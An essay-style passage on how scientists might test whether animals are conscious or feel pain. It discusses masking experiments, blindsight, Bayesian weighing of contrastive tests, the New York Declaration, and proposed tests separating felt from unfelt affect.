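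In the experiment with stars, such a theory would have to explain why the visual system responds both to stars shown briefly and to stars shown for longer, but learns to look away only from those shown for longer. Ben-Haim and colleagues could propose that only conscious thought can inhibit an automatic response. Hampton would then ask why inhibiting it requires consciousness.

No theory of what consciousness does has general support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists recent proposals that consciousness helps an animal form justified beliefs, work out what to credit or blame for an outcome, have a sense of self, or control a complicated body. Many of these proposals are compatible, so consciousness might do several of these things, but researchers don't agree about that either.

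*How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022) collects its authors' short answers to the question in its title. The philosopher Matthias Michel's answer helps explain why a theory is so hard to find. When you reach for a cup of coffee, your experience of the cup seems to guide your hand, but research on the visual system indicates that an unconscious visual state guides it. Even when a conscious state does cause an action, an unconscious one might have caused the same action. Michel thinks researchers should first find out what unconscious minds can do, starting with people.

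Hampton's demand is reasonable if the aim is proof, but evidence can come before proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people recognised gold by its shine and softness long before they knew about atoms. These signs were fallible, but they picked out samples worth studying, and that study eventually led to a theory. Consciousness may be harder because researchers disagree even about the initial signs. Supporters of global workspace theory, for example, look for working memory and attention, while supporters of integrated information theory look at how a system is physically organised and doubt that its abilities matter.

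### What if consciousness does nothing?

According to epiphenomenalism, physical processes cause experiences, but experiences have no effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley defended this view in 1874, partly because of experiments with frogs. A frog with a severed spinal cord, or with large parts of its brain removed, kept many of its usual reflexes. Huxley thought that a frog without a brain could not be conscious, and concluded that consciousness was not needed for the behaviour.

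Hampton warns that if this view is right, we may never be able to detect consciousness in anyone but ourselves. Behaviour could still be a sign of experience if one brain process caused both, just as a measles rash is a sign of fever even though neither causes the other. But we would need to know that the process causes experience. We know that measles causes fever because we can measure fever. To find out which brain processes cause experiences, researchers rely on what people say, and if epiphenomenalism is true, a person's experience of a star has no influence on whether they say "I saw it". The problem would therefore affect experiments on people as well as animals.

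William James argued against epiphenomenalism in 1890. Our pains and pleasures generally match what is bad and good for our bodies, as when burning hurts and breathing doesn't. Natural selection could explain this match if feelings influence what we do. If they have no effects, it is hard to see why burns don't feel delightful and breathing isn't agony. An epiphenomenalist would have to say that the match is a coincidence or that some law of nature happens to fit feelings to bodily needs.

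James's argument gives us good reason to think that feelings do something, but it does not show what they do, and it applies best to pleasure and pain. It gives us much less reason to think that an animal needs to consciously experience a star to look away from it.

### Unconscious processing and nonconscious creatures

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, raise a problem that would remain even if researchers knew exactly what people can do without awareness. They use "unconscious" for processing that a conscious creature is not aware of, and "nonconscious" for processing in a creature that has no consciousness. Masking experiments with people compare conscious with unconscious processing. If we use the results to decide whether a crab is conscious, we have to assume that the same differences separate conscious from nonconscious creatures.

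Browning and Veit compare this to studying dead animals to learn how to recognise life. Dead animals decompose and living ones do not, but a rock doesn't decompose either, so the absence of decomposition doesn't show that something is alive. A dead animal is a special kind of lifeless thing, and unconscious processing in a person may likewise be a special kind of processing without experience.

The assumption could fail if nonconscious creatures can do things that people can only do consciously. Browning and Veit take an example from Ginsburg and Jablonka, in which a young animal finds food by an innate, unconscious process. As it grows up and learns about different foods, conscious processing takes over. If the animal then loses the original mechanism, an experimenter who tests the adult will find that it can't look for food unconsciously, but would be wrong to conclude that no creature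 can.

The assumption could also fail in the opposite direction, because some things people do unconsciously may depend on their being conscious at other times. People sometimes drive home and remember nothing of the journey, but they had to learn to drive first, and that may have required consciousness. If a creature that had never been conscious could not develop such a habit, then a behaviour that people can perform without awareness could still be evidence that an animal is conscious. Some of the evidence that sleepwalking and blindsight seemed to undermine would then count after all.

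Browning and Veit call this the indicator validity problem. They also describe an extrapolation problem: a sign of consciousness that works for humans might not work for other species. They answer that animals share ancestors with us. If two species inherited the same brain structures and use them in the same way, it would be surprising if those structures produced experience in only one. They are therefore fairly comfortable applying human indicators to animals, but think our confidence should fall as the similarities decrease.

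Shared ancestry helps most when the common ancestor already had the system. The last common ancestor of humans and bees may have been a wormlike animal, and a system for overruling reflexes could have evolved separately in our line and theirs. Browning and Veit reply that even distant relatives may share more than they seem to. Biologists once thought that eyes had evolved independently in different groups of animals, until they found that the same gene, PAX6, was involved in all of them. But a fly's eye still works very differently from ours. A shared genetic starting point would not show whether a bee's memory has whatever feature makes some of our own processing conscious.

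### Could an animal live on blindsight?

Another reply is that an animal could not survive on unfelt perception alone. In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2013) argue that consciousness arose in the first vertebrates, at least 520 million years ago. They consider the objection that fish and frogs might have only the kinds of unconscious perception that researchers have found in people. Unconscious vision in people is short-lived, inflexible and of little use for making decisions, and Feinberg and Mallatt argue that a fish or frog with nothing better would soon be eaten.

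Feinberg and Mallatt give the example of lampreys, jawless fish from one of the oldest vertebrate lineages. Parasitic lampreys track other fish by sight and smell, and migrate long distances to find streams suitable for spawning. Some males wait near a mating pair for the right moment, then wrap themselves around the couple and release their own sperm over the eggs. Feinberg and Mallatt think such varied behaviour requires conscious perception.

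The argument counts against the suggestion that lampreys rely on something like human blindsight, but not against the case of the imaginary crab, whose second system gives it memory and flexibility. Feinberg and Mallatt allow that fish, amphibians and reptiles might rely on elaborate unconscious processes that go far beyond anything in the human experiments. Their theory would rule this out, because it links consciousness to a particular way of mapping the senses in the brain, but they accept that this depends on the theory being true.

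Feinberg and Mallatt also argue that human unconscious perception is so closely tied to human conscious perception that it is mostly irrelevant to fish. But if it is irrelevant, we can't use its limitations to judge how well a fish could see if its vision were unfelt. Even in primates, vision without the primary visual cortex can be more useful than they suggest. The monkey Helen could walk around obstacles and pick up currants, though she took years to develop these abilities, and a keeper fed and protected her.

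Feinberg and Mallatt also argue from what people lose after damage to the visual cortex. Some abilities disappear along with awareness, and others survive. They ask why only those abilities would disappear if awareness had nothing to do with them. But the damaged area may have both supported those abilities and produced experience. The loss would then show that the two occur together in people, but not that another animal needs experience to have the same abilities.

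### Is experience the best explanation?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we probably infer that other people are conscious because that best explains what they do. If they felt nothing, everything they say about their experiences would be a mysterious mass delusion. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It isn't deduction, so it might work for animals even without a proof that only conscious creatures could behave as they do.

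In his answer for Birch and colleagues, Andrew Crump describes a case that he thinks would convince "all but the fiercest critic". An animal has a cluster of abilities that consciousness makes easier in people, subliminal stimuli switch off the whole cluster, and the animal treats stimuli as absent even when it can still respond to them. The last finding would help confirm that the subliminal stimuli really were subliminal.

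Crump also suggests tests that use visual illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because they lie between converging lines. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones. Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that presenting the stimuli subliminally eliminates the Ponzo illusion in people but not the Ebbinghaus illusion. If masking had the same selective effect on an animal, Crump argues, a critic would have to invent an unconscious process that looked and acted just like human consciousness.

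These illusions would be a good test because there is no obvious reason for an animal to lose one and keep the other. If an animal did so, as people do, it would be a strange coincidence unless the animal processed the illusions in much the same way. A critic could accept that the processing is similar and still say that it is felt only in people, but would then need some reason for treating the two species differently.

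The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that monkeys with blindsight have lost conscious vision. He accepts that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, since an animal might spend its whole life responding to visual stimuli without consciously seeing them, as blindsight patients do in their blind field. But conscious vision in people depends on a pathway from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe. Monkeys have the same pathway, and damage to it has the same effects on what they can and can't do. Lamme says that to deny the monkeys lost conscious vision, we would have to believe in "a mysterious extra ingredient that animals don't have".

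The critic's ingredient could be an ordinary difference between human and monkey brains. A higher-order theorist could say, for instance, that the monkeys can't represent their own mental states in the way that consciousness requires. Researchers can investigate that claim, but a critic who can't name any relevant difference has little reason to deny that the monkeys have experiences. Bees differ from humans in many obvious ways, and it is hard to know which of these matter for consciousness.

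### How much should a contrast change our minds?

We can make the disagreement more precise with probabilities. Suppose you think an animal has a 0.2 probability of being sentient, in the broad sense that it experiences anything, and you then learn that it has passed a contrastive test. How far you should change your mind depends on how likely the animal was to pass if it is sentient and how likely it was to pass if it is not.

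Assume that an animal of this kind would show the contrast with a probability of 0.9 if it is sentient and 0.3 if it feels nothing. With a starting probability of 0.2 that the animal is sentient, the probability that it is sentient and shows the contrast is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that it is not sentient but shows the contrast is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Since it did show the contrast, the probability that it is sentient is now 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

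The result changes if we keep the other numbers the same and vary only the probability that an unfeeling animal would pass:

| Chance that an unfeeling animal shows the contrast | Probability of sentience after the test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the contrast is equally likely whether or not the animal feels anything, so the test gives no evidence either way. Gutfreund sees the experiment with stars like this. Crump would put the chance of the contrast appearing without feeling much lower, at least for an animal that passed all the tests he describes.

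Being able to imagine an unfeeling animal that passes the test shows only that the chance of one passing isn't zero. But setting that chance at 0.9 needs a justification too, since it means that animals without experience would develop two modes of processing as reliably as animals with it. Researchers can't measure the chance because they have no sample of animals known to feel nothing. If you thought 0.3 and 0.9 were equally likely to be right, you could use the average, 0.6, and passing the test would still raise the probability that the animal feels slightly, to 0.27.

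How much a pass raises the probability of sentience depends on the ratio between the two chances. If only 0.3 of sentient animals and 0.1 of unfeeling ones would pass, the probability of sentience after a pass is again 0.43. Failing would reduce the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03 with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, but only to about 0.16 with chances of 0.3 and 0.1. The second pair fits Dung's view that passing should raise our confidence more than failing lowers it, because many sentient animals might be unable to do the task.

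### Why more tasks may not help

Suppose an animal passes three tests, each of which a sentient animal has a 0.9 chance of passing and an unfeeling animal a 0.3 chance. If the results were independent, the probability that the animal is sentient would rise from 0.2 to 0.43, then 0.69, then 0.87. But suppose all three tasks depend on one memory system, like the second system in the imaginary crab, and any animal with this system will pass every test. Suppose also that a sentient animal has a 0.9 chance of having the system and an unfeeling animal a 0.3 chance.

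The animal's first pass then shows that it has the memory system, which raises the probability of sentience to 0.43. We now expect it to pass every later test whether or not it feels anything, so further passes leave the probability at 0.43. Real experiments are less reliable, and repeating them could make us surer that the animal has the system, but even certainty about that would not raise the probability above 0.43. To raise it further, we would need evidence about whether the system is felt.

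When many abilities fail at the same threshold, that is good evidence that a single system supports them, which is why Crump and Birch recommend looking for this pattern. But the stronger that evidence is, the less each additional ability adds to the case for experience.

Browning and Veit point out that masking, trace conditioning and learning across the senses all rely on the assumption that unconscious processing in people resembles processing in nonconscious creatures. If that is wrong, all three tests could mislead us. They recommend combining evidence that relies on different assumptions, such as trace conditioning, avoidance of harmful stimuli and suitably complex brain circuits. This is sensible, though avoidance alone would add very little, since, as they note, bacteria move away from acid.

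Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein have a related worry about clusters of abilities. Some clusters have a common explanation, while others are "clutters", abilities that just happen to occur together. They think researchers need to know something about the mechanisms behind consciousness to tell which they have found, and so can't rely on a list of abilities for long without a theory.

### Machines with two unfelt modes

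If current machines feel nothing, they are real examples of complex behaviour without experience. Crump and others proposed eight criteria for judging whether animals such as crabs are sentient. In *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins argues in response that simple machines could easily meet all eight.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) describes artificial agents that show something like the contrasts proposed for telling felt from unfelt processing. Phua trained small neural networks to act in a simple grid world. Some had a "self-model", a component that monitored the agent's internal state and the actions it was about to take. When Phua disabled the self-model, the agents did the task about as well as before, but their confidence no longer distinguished their right decisions from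 their wrong ones. Phua calls this a synthetic form of blindsight and states that the agents are not conscious, with or without the self-model.

The patient GY's bets showed a similar pattern, since they tracked his accuracy less well on his blind side. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) recounts one comparison in which the bets scored 0.25 on that side and 0.45 on his sighted side, even though his answers were more accurate on the blind side. It is therefore plausible that consciousness helps with judging one's own decisions, which is the kind of proposal Hampton asks for. But Phua's agents suggest that a machine can have that ability, and lose it, without ever feeling anything.

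The agents' blindsight is not very surprising, because Phua designed the self-model to do the monitoring. In another experiment, Phua removed the "workspace" through which the agents' components shared information, and several measures of access collapsed at the same time. An experimenter who saw the same pattern in an animal might take it as a sign of consciousness.

The same pattern could still be stronger evidence of feeling in an animal than in a machine. Browning and Veit think that indicators may work for animals but fail for machines, because machines don't share our ancestry or our biology. Ginsburg and Jablonka similarly hold that a robot might do without consciousness what evolved animals use consciousness to do. Phua's agents show that a system without feeling can produce the pattern, but not how often evolution has produced such systems. We would need to know that to fill in the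 second number in the probability example.

### Starting from the assumption that animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2022), in *All Animals are Conscious*, rejects the usual method of choosing markers of consciousness and looking for them in one species after another. She argues that this method practically guarantees a positive result for any animal researchers choose, even a sponge, which has no neurons.

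Andrews develops the point with nematode worms in a 2024 article. According to Andrews's summary in *New paper in Mind & Language*, we can accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chooses the last option. A reliable test would need a secure theory of consciousness, and Andrews thinks researchers are more likely to find one if they assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ.

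Andrews's assumption that animals are conscious could lead to experiments on animals that researchers now ignore, and a theory based on many kinds of animal might be better than one based on people and monkeys. But the assumption is not evidence that they are conscious. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) distinguishes the hypothesis that current evidence supports best from a working hypothesis, which researchers adopt because it is likely to lead to progress. Someone could adopt Andrews's assumption as a working hypothesis and still think the probability that a worm is sentient is only 0.2.

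If researchers already assume that a crab is conscious, a contrast might help them find out which of its processes are felt, but they can't use the result as evidence that the crab is conscious. They also need to make sure that a theory built on this assumption doesn't count worms as conscious only because the original data included them. Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, accepts that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

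### The New York Declaration

Andrews and others announced the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a public statement of what researchers agree on, at a conference at New York University on 19 April 2024. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that about three dozen scientists had signed it by then, and that people at the event argued, sometimes heatedly, about whether issuing such a statement was wise. The number of signatories later passed 500.

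The signatories declared "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds. They also saw "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. The second claim is much weaker. A probability of 0.2 might count as a realistic possibility, so someone could sign without thinking that crabs are probably conscious.

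Some philosophers objected to the whole approach. Two days after the New York declaration, *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) accused the New York signatories of using a confused concept of consciousness, inherited from Descartes, that wrongly places colours and sounds in the mind.

In The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objects that the declaration's supporters cite evidence of learning, memory and problem-solving, which shows that animals can behave flexibly but not that they have experiences. People with blindsight can avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats in their blind field, and even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. Lau would like to believe that mammals and birds are probably conscious, but considers the findings so far to be far from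 definitive.

Lau also worries that premature claims of agreement could discourage researchers from developing better methods and make other scientists take the field less seriously. According to Lau, statements about fish sentience have reportedly already made some research harder to fund.

The signatories don't have to show that every alternative is impossible, since evidence can be strong without being unequivocal, but they do need some reason to think that flexible behaviour is more likely in animals that feel. When Lau put the objection to Birch, who helped write the declaration, Birch replied that experience and the abilities behind flexible behaviour are different concepts but may in fact be the same thing, or at least closely related. Lau answers that blindsight already shows that such abilities can occur without experience. It shows this for a few abilities in people who are otherwise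 conscious, and Birch and Lau disagree about how much it tells us about other animals.

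## Can felt pain and pleasure be separated from unfelt reactions?

An animal could pass every visual test described so far and still be incapable of suffering. Those tests are meant to detect sentience in the broad sense, whereas an animal's welfare depends mostly on whether its experiences feel good or bad. In people, visual experience and pain can be lost separately. Mason and Lavery point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still feel pain, and that people who can't feel pain still see, hear and enjoy things.

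The same might be true of whole species. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, have passed a version of the mirror test, which checks whether an animal connects a reflection with its own body. Mason and Lavery take this as strong evidence that the wrasse consciously see and sense their own movements, but not as evidence that they feel pain. An animal with poor eyesight could also fail every visual test and still feel pain.

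Researchers can't simply repeat the masking experiments with pain. A mask works because a second image interferes with the first, and nobody has found anything that interferes with the pain of a burn in the same way. Browning and Birch write, "There is no equivalent of backward masking for affect", where affect means any state with a positive or negative value, such as pleasure or fear. Hiding a touch from awareness would not be enough either, because pain combines a sensation of injury in a particular place with the unpleasantness that makes it bad.

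### Reacting to harm without feeling it

If you touch a hot stove, a circuit in your spinal cord pulls your hand away, and you feel the pain slightly later, once the signal has reached your brain. Such circuits can also work in someone who shows no sign of feeling anything. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has reviewed the evidence on invertebrate consciousness, notes that pinching a comatose patient's leg can make the leg pull back. This is nociception, apparently without pain. A crab that pulls away from a hot probe may also be reacting without feeling pain.

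Emotions, like reflexes, have parts that can occur separately. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) describes five components of emotion, which are feeling, thinking, readiness to act, outward expression and changes in the body. A frightened person usually feels dread, watches the threat, wants to run, looks afraid and has a racing heart. But these components are only loosely coordinated. Biologists can therefore study the other four in an animal without deciding whether it has feelings, but those four don't guarantee a feeling. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) reports that drugs that reduce people's feelings of fear often leave their basic defensive reactions intact, and that drugs that suppress those reactions have little effect on the feeling.

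### Can people like or dislike something without feeling it?

In a well-known experiment on unfelt affect, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005, *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*) asked 39 students to judge whether faces on a screen were male or female. Each of these faces masked another, which appeared just before it for 16 milliseconds with a happy, neutral or angry expression. After eight trials with the same expression, the students poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted. They also rated their mood, some before drinking and some after.

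The hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank. According to the experimenters' statistical model, a student who was one standard deviation thirstier than average would drink 12 millilitres after angry faces, 29 after neutral ones and 46 after happy ones. The faces had no significant effect on drinking among students who weren't thirsty. The thirsty students' reported mood did not differ significantly between happy and angry faces. On a scale from −5 to 5, the model's estimates were 1.7 after happy faces and 2.3 after angry ones. Winkielman and colleagues concluded that the faces had caused affective reactions that changed the students' behaviour without being felt.

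In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and rated the drink. Very thirsty students who rated it straight after seeing the faces would pay an estimated 38 cents for a can if the faces were happy, and 10 cents if they were angry. The experimenters measured mood with 20 words, such as "excited", "irritable" and "strong", and again found no effect on thirsty students. However, these students said they wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup instead of a sip or two. They may have felt a stronger desire for the drink even though their mood was the same. If so, the affective reaction was not entirely unfelt.

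Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, doubt that the faces were hidden. The experimenters had tested this by flashing a face and asking students which of two faces it was. Students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. But the two options always had the same expression and differed only in sex or ethnicity, so the test didn't show whether students could see the expression, which was the part supposed to affect them. In an earlier experiment by Murphy and Zajonc, people could tell happy faces from angry ones under similar conditions.

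This objection weakens the claim that the faces were subliminal more than the claim that the affect was unfelt, because even a clearly visible face might cause an unfelt reaction. But if students had faint experiences of the faces, they might also have had feelings too weak to change a mood rating.

A questionnaire can also easily miss a feeling if it uses the wrong rating scale. In their own experiments, Shevrin and colleagues flashed pleasant and unpleasant words so faintly that people could not tell whether there was a word on the screen. The words did not change how pleasant people's moods were. But when the experimenters switched from one kind of word to the other, people rated themselves higher on "potency", roughly how powerful they felt, after the pleasant words. A researcher who had asked only about pleasantness would have missed this change. Such an omission probably doesn't explain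 the results with the drink, since the list of 20 words in that study included "strong".

The faces may also have influenced the students without causing any affect. Zhang and Winkielman distinguish three ways in which a facial expression can influence behaviour: through an inference about its meaning, a conscious feeling, or an unfelt affective reaction. A dinner host's smile may encourage you to try an unfamiliar drink because you take it as permission, as you would a thumbs-up. In one experiment they describe, people playing dice against an android smiled when it frowned, because the frown meant that they had won. If the hidden smiles acted as a kind of permission, the students had unconscious information about the drink but not unconscious pleasure.

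The same laboratory found the drinking effect again. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) showed 50 students happy and angry faces for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. Students drank an average of 34 grams after the brief happy faces and 27 after the brief angry ones, compared with 41 and 32 grams when the faces were shown for longer. As before, the effect came mainly from thirsty students, and mood did not change significantly. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion about mood "very tentative", because showing that there was no change would take a much larger sample, and a more sensitive measure might have found one.

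There seems to be no independent replication of the drinking effect, and related findings are in doubt. Rethink Priorities cites an experiment in which thirsty people preferred a brand of iced tea after its name was shown too briefly for them to see. Huestegge presented an attempt to replicate this kind of effect at a 2024 conference, under the heading "A failure to replicate". Unfelt affect in people is plausible, but the evidence from subliminal faces is too weak to support much of a case about animals.

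### How good are the usual signs of pain?

To compare 12 groups of animals, Rethink Priorities listed 53 features that might indicate experiences that feel good or bad. It then asked which of these features can occur unconsciously in people. The features most likely to do so were some simple kinds of learning, such as classical conditioning and learning to avoid a food that made you ill, and almost all the reactions to harmful stimuli, with the possible exception of fighting back.

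This is weaker evidence against the usual signs of pain than it sounds, because the review put reactions in this group if people don't produce them intentionally, even if people could report them. For example, someone who jerks a hand away from a hot stove does so unintentionally but still feels the burn. The review also warns that a function that can operate unconsciously may usually be conscious.

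Mason and Lavery use a stricter standard. They look for responses in subjects they assume feel nothing: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. If any of these subjects can produce a response, they argue, a sceptic could accept that a fish does the same and still think it "no more sentient than a potato". Only the last group consists of people, so for each sign of pain it matters whether the evidence against it comes from humans.

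**Wound tending.** Bees groom an antenna after an experimenter touches it with a hot probe, and octopuses groom injured arms. Some crabs and shrimp rub their wounds, though one attempt to replicate this failed. The evidence that wound tending can be unfelt comes from rats without a cerebrum, not from people. These rats lick or bite an injured spot, cry out and try to escape, but they go back to sitting still or grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. Intact rats keep licking the injury and avoid the experimenter. Tending that outlasts the stimulus is therefore better evidence of feeling than a brief response. But signals from a burn can continue after the probe is removed, and they might keep an animal grooming whether or not it feels them.

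**Learned avoidance.** People can apparently learn to associate an image they did not consciously see with an electric shock, though researchers dispute this. Even if they can, the experimenters hid only the image, so the experiments suggest that people can learn from an unfelt signal of harm, but not that they can learn from unfelt harm. Stronger evidence for learning from unfelt harm comes from other organisms. A rat's disconnected spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks, and a single-celled organism can learn to avoid brightly lit places where it received them. Cats without a cerebrum slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and could also learn the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. Reversal learning alone is therefore weak evidence of feeling, though Birch counts only *rapid* reversal learning as a sign of consciousness.

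**Trade-offs.** Bumblebees tolerate a hot feeder for better sugar, and hermit crabs shocked inside their shells are less likely to leave a good shell than a poor one. The closest human evidence is that people squeeze a handle harder when a subliminal image shows that more money is at stake. They can adjust their effort to a reward they did not consciously see, but the experiment didn't test whether they could weigh a reward against a harm they couldn't feel. Rats without a cerebrum swallow more sugar solution when they are hungry, so some adjustment to the body's needs doesn't require a cerebrum. The bees did something harder, since they relied on what they had learned about each colour.

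Injured trout behave more normally after morphine. Morphine relieves pain in people, but it can also act directly on reflexes. It weakens the tail reflex even in rats whose spinal cord has no connection to the brain, so a weaker reaction after morphine doesn't show that an animal had been in pain. Seeking out a painkiller may be better evidence of pain. Injured octopuses prefer a chamber where they received a painkiller. Injured bees don't take more morphine than uninjured ones, but this may only mean that morphine doesn't relieve pain in insects.

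There is little direct evidence that people show three of these four signs without feeling anything, and the human evidence on learned avoidance is about unseen signals. The case against these signs depends mostly on rats and cats without a cerebrum, and not everyone agrees that such animals feel nothing. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who worked with Shevrin on the subliminal-word experiments, held that affect arises deep in the brainstem and is always conscious. Rats without a cerebrum still have much of their brainstem, so on his view their cries might express real distress. Mason and Lavery acknowledge the disagreement but point out that research guidelines already treat these animals as unable to feel pain.

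Mason and Lavery also argue that a long list of such signs is hardly better than a short one, because responses that fit equally well with feeling and not feeling leave the question open, however many there are. That is true if the fit is equal, but showing that a response *can* occur without feeling doesn't show that it is as likely without feeling as with it. The difference between a rat that licks its paw for a moment and one that nurses it for an hour suggests that some responses, if measured carefully, may still be some evidence of feeling.

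Mason and Lavery are sceptical about the evidence that fish are sentient, but they work on improving the lives of zebrafish and treat fish as though they were sentient. They reason that causing a great deal of suffering by mistake would be worse than taking unnecessary care.

### Asking an animal how it feels

Mason and Lavery suggest replacing the usual signs with several tests that they think are more likely to require feeling. One would have animals report their own internal states, building on experiments in which rats learned to press one lever after receiving a particular drug and another when they had not. Rats trained with PTZ, a drug that causes anxiety, also pressed the PTZ lever when exposed to a cat. Anti-anxiety drugs stopped them from recognising PTZ. Other rats learned to press a lever when they had an alcohol hangover, and also pressed it when they were withdrawing from morphine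 or when the experimenters had shifted their day by eight hours.

These results are striking because the drug, the cat and the jet lag have little in common apart from how they might feel. But a racing heart could also serve as the cue, and a rat could detect it without feeling anxious. Pigeons without a cerebrum can learn to use a coloured light to tell whether pecking will bring food. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest a harder test, in which animals must be right more than 90 per cent of the time, since people responding to cues they are unaware of seem to reach 60 or 70 per cent at best. They would also penalise wrong answers, let the animal opt out, and make it wait before answering, as the crows did. These changes would exclude weak guesses, but an animal might still pass by using a strong bodily signal that it doesn't feel.

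Mason and Lavery also propose a "mirror test with biting parasite". A fish would see two kinds of mark on its head in a mirror, such as a black triangle that stings and a white circle that doesn't. The experimenter would later put a harmless triangle or circle on its tail, where the fish can see it directly, and check whether the triangle bothered it more. For comparison, the same marks would appear on the side of the tank. If the triangle upset the fish only when it was on the fish's own body, the fish would have connected the mark with itself. But it might have connected the mark with an unfelt signal of damage, and then the test would show body awareness plus nociception.

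Another proposal adapts tests of memory for past events. An experimenter would expose an animal to different smells while it was hungry, injured or receiving something pleasant, and later have it choose the smell that went with the worse state. Mason and Lavery suggest giving people similar memory tasks with subliminal and supraliminal cues, to find out whether success depends on awareness. Without that check, their tests have the same weakness as the ones they want to replace, because an animal might succeed without awareness.

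### What would a contrastive test for pain need?

Masking lets an experimenter present the same image both seen and unseen. Separating felt from unfelt affect in this way would require presenting the same harm or reward both felt and unfelt. Most available methods change more than the feeling. Reducing a painful heat stimulus weakens the sensory signal as well as the pain, and morphine also dampens reflexes in the spinal cord. Anaesthesia can leave the harm itself unchanged. In some experiments, researchers gave animals a flavour to taste, anaesthetised them, and then made them ill. The animals still learned to avoid the flavour. Unless they felt ill after waking, they learned from an illness they never felt. But anaesthesia also changes almost everything else in the brain, so any difference between these animals and awake ones might have nothing to do with feeling.

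In another experiment, described by Mason and Lavery, former opioid users pressed a lever for doses of morphine so low that they said they couldn't feel them. The reward itself, and not just a picture announcing it, seems to have been unfelt. However, the experimenters had told the participants what to do, so the result doesn't show that an unfelt reward can teach someone a new action.

The experimenter also has to calibrate the test on people by asking about the feeling as well as the stimulus, because someone may see an angry face and feel no anger, or feel uneasy without knowing there was a face. The experiments with the drink show that researchers should ask about desire as well as mood, and ask at once. In the second study, the faces affected the price students would pay only if they rated the drink before rating their mood. By the time these students rated their mood, a brief feeling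 might already have faded. The students who rated their mood straight away reported no change, but the faces didn't affect the price they would pay either.

Finally, the test needs a task that people do differently depending on whether they feel the harm or reward. The amount they drink doesn't meet this requirement, because brief and clearly visible faces had similar effects on it. Murphy and Zajonc (1993) did report a contrast: smiling and frowning faces changed how much people liked Chinese characters, but only when the faces were subliminal. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) gives reasons to distrust this result. In the first experiment, with 16 people in the subliminal group, all four comparisons were barely significant, with test statistics between 2.23 and 2.59 when significance required about 2.13. Real effects measured in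 so few people should vary more than that. The blogger also tried a related experiment with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets, and it didn't work. Even if the original result is sound, it is a contrast between seen and unseen faces, not between felt and unfelt affect.

Learning a new action may be a better task. Paul and colleagues suggested testing whether people must consciously feel rewards and punishments to learn from them, and Mason and Lavery propose an experiment to do this. People would have a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One device would deliver an imperceptible reward, such as a tiny dose of a pleasant drug, another an imperceptible punishment, and the third nothing. If people quickly came to prefer the rewarding device when they could feel the reward, but never did when they couldn't, that would be evidence that feeling helps with this kind of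 learning. The experiments by Skora and colleagues don't answer the question, because they hid the symbols that predicted a reward and not the reward itself.

If feeling turns out to be necessary for learning new actions to get rewards, Mason and Lavery think some fish have already passed the test. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival. If people can learn from unfelt rewards, Mason and Lavery would try harder tests, such as whether people can switch to a different movement when something blocks the one they learned. Rats without a cerebrum could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water. This fits the idea that new actions require something that reflexes don't, but those rats had lost much more than the ability to feel.

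Mason and Lavery published these as proposals in 2022, and none of the human experiments described here meets all three requirements. Testing animals this way would bring back the signal-strength confound, since an imperceptible dose is also a weak one. An experimenter could use Crump and Birch's remedy, raising the dose in small steps to see whether several kinds of learning begin at the same point while simpler reactions begin earlier. For an injured animal, the equivalent would be a series of increasingly strong harms, starting well below the level that makes people say "that hurts". The human calibration would be only a rough guide to where that level lies in a bee or a trout, whose nerves respond to different temperatures and chemicals from ours.
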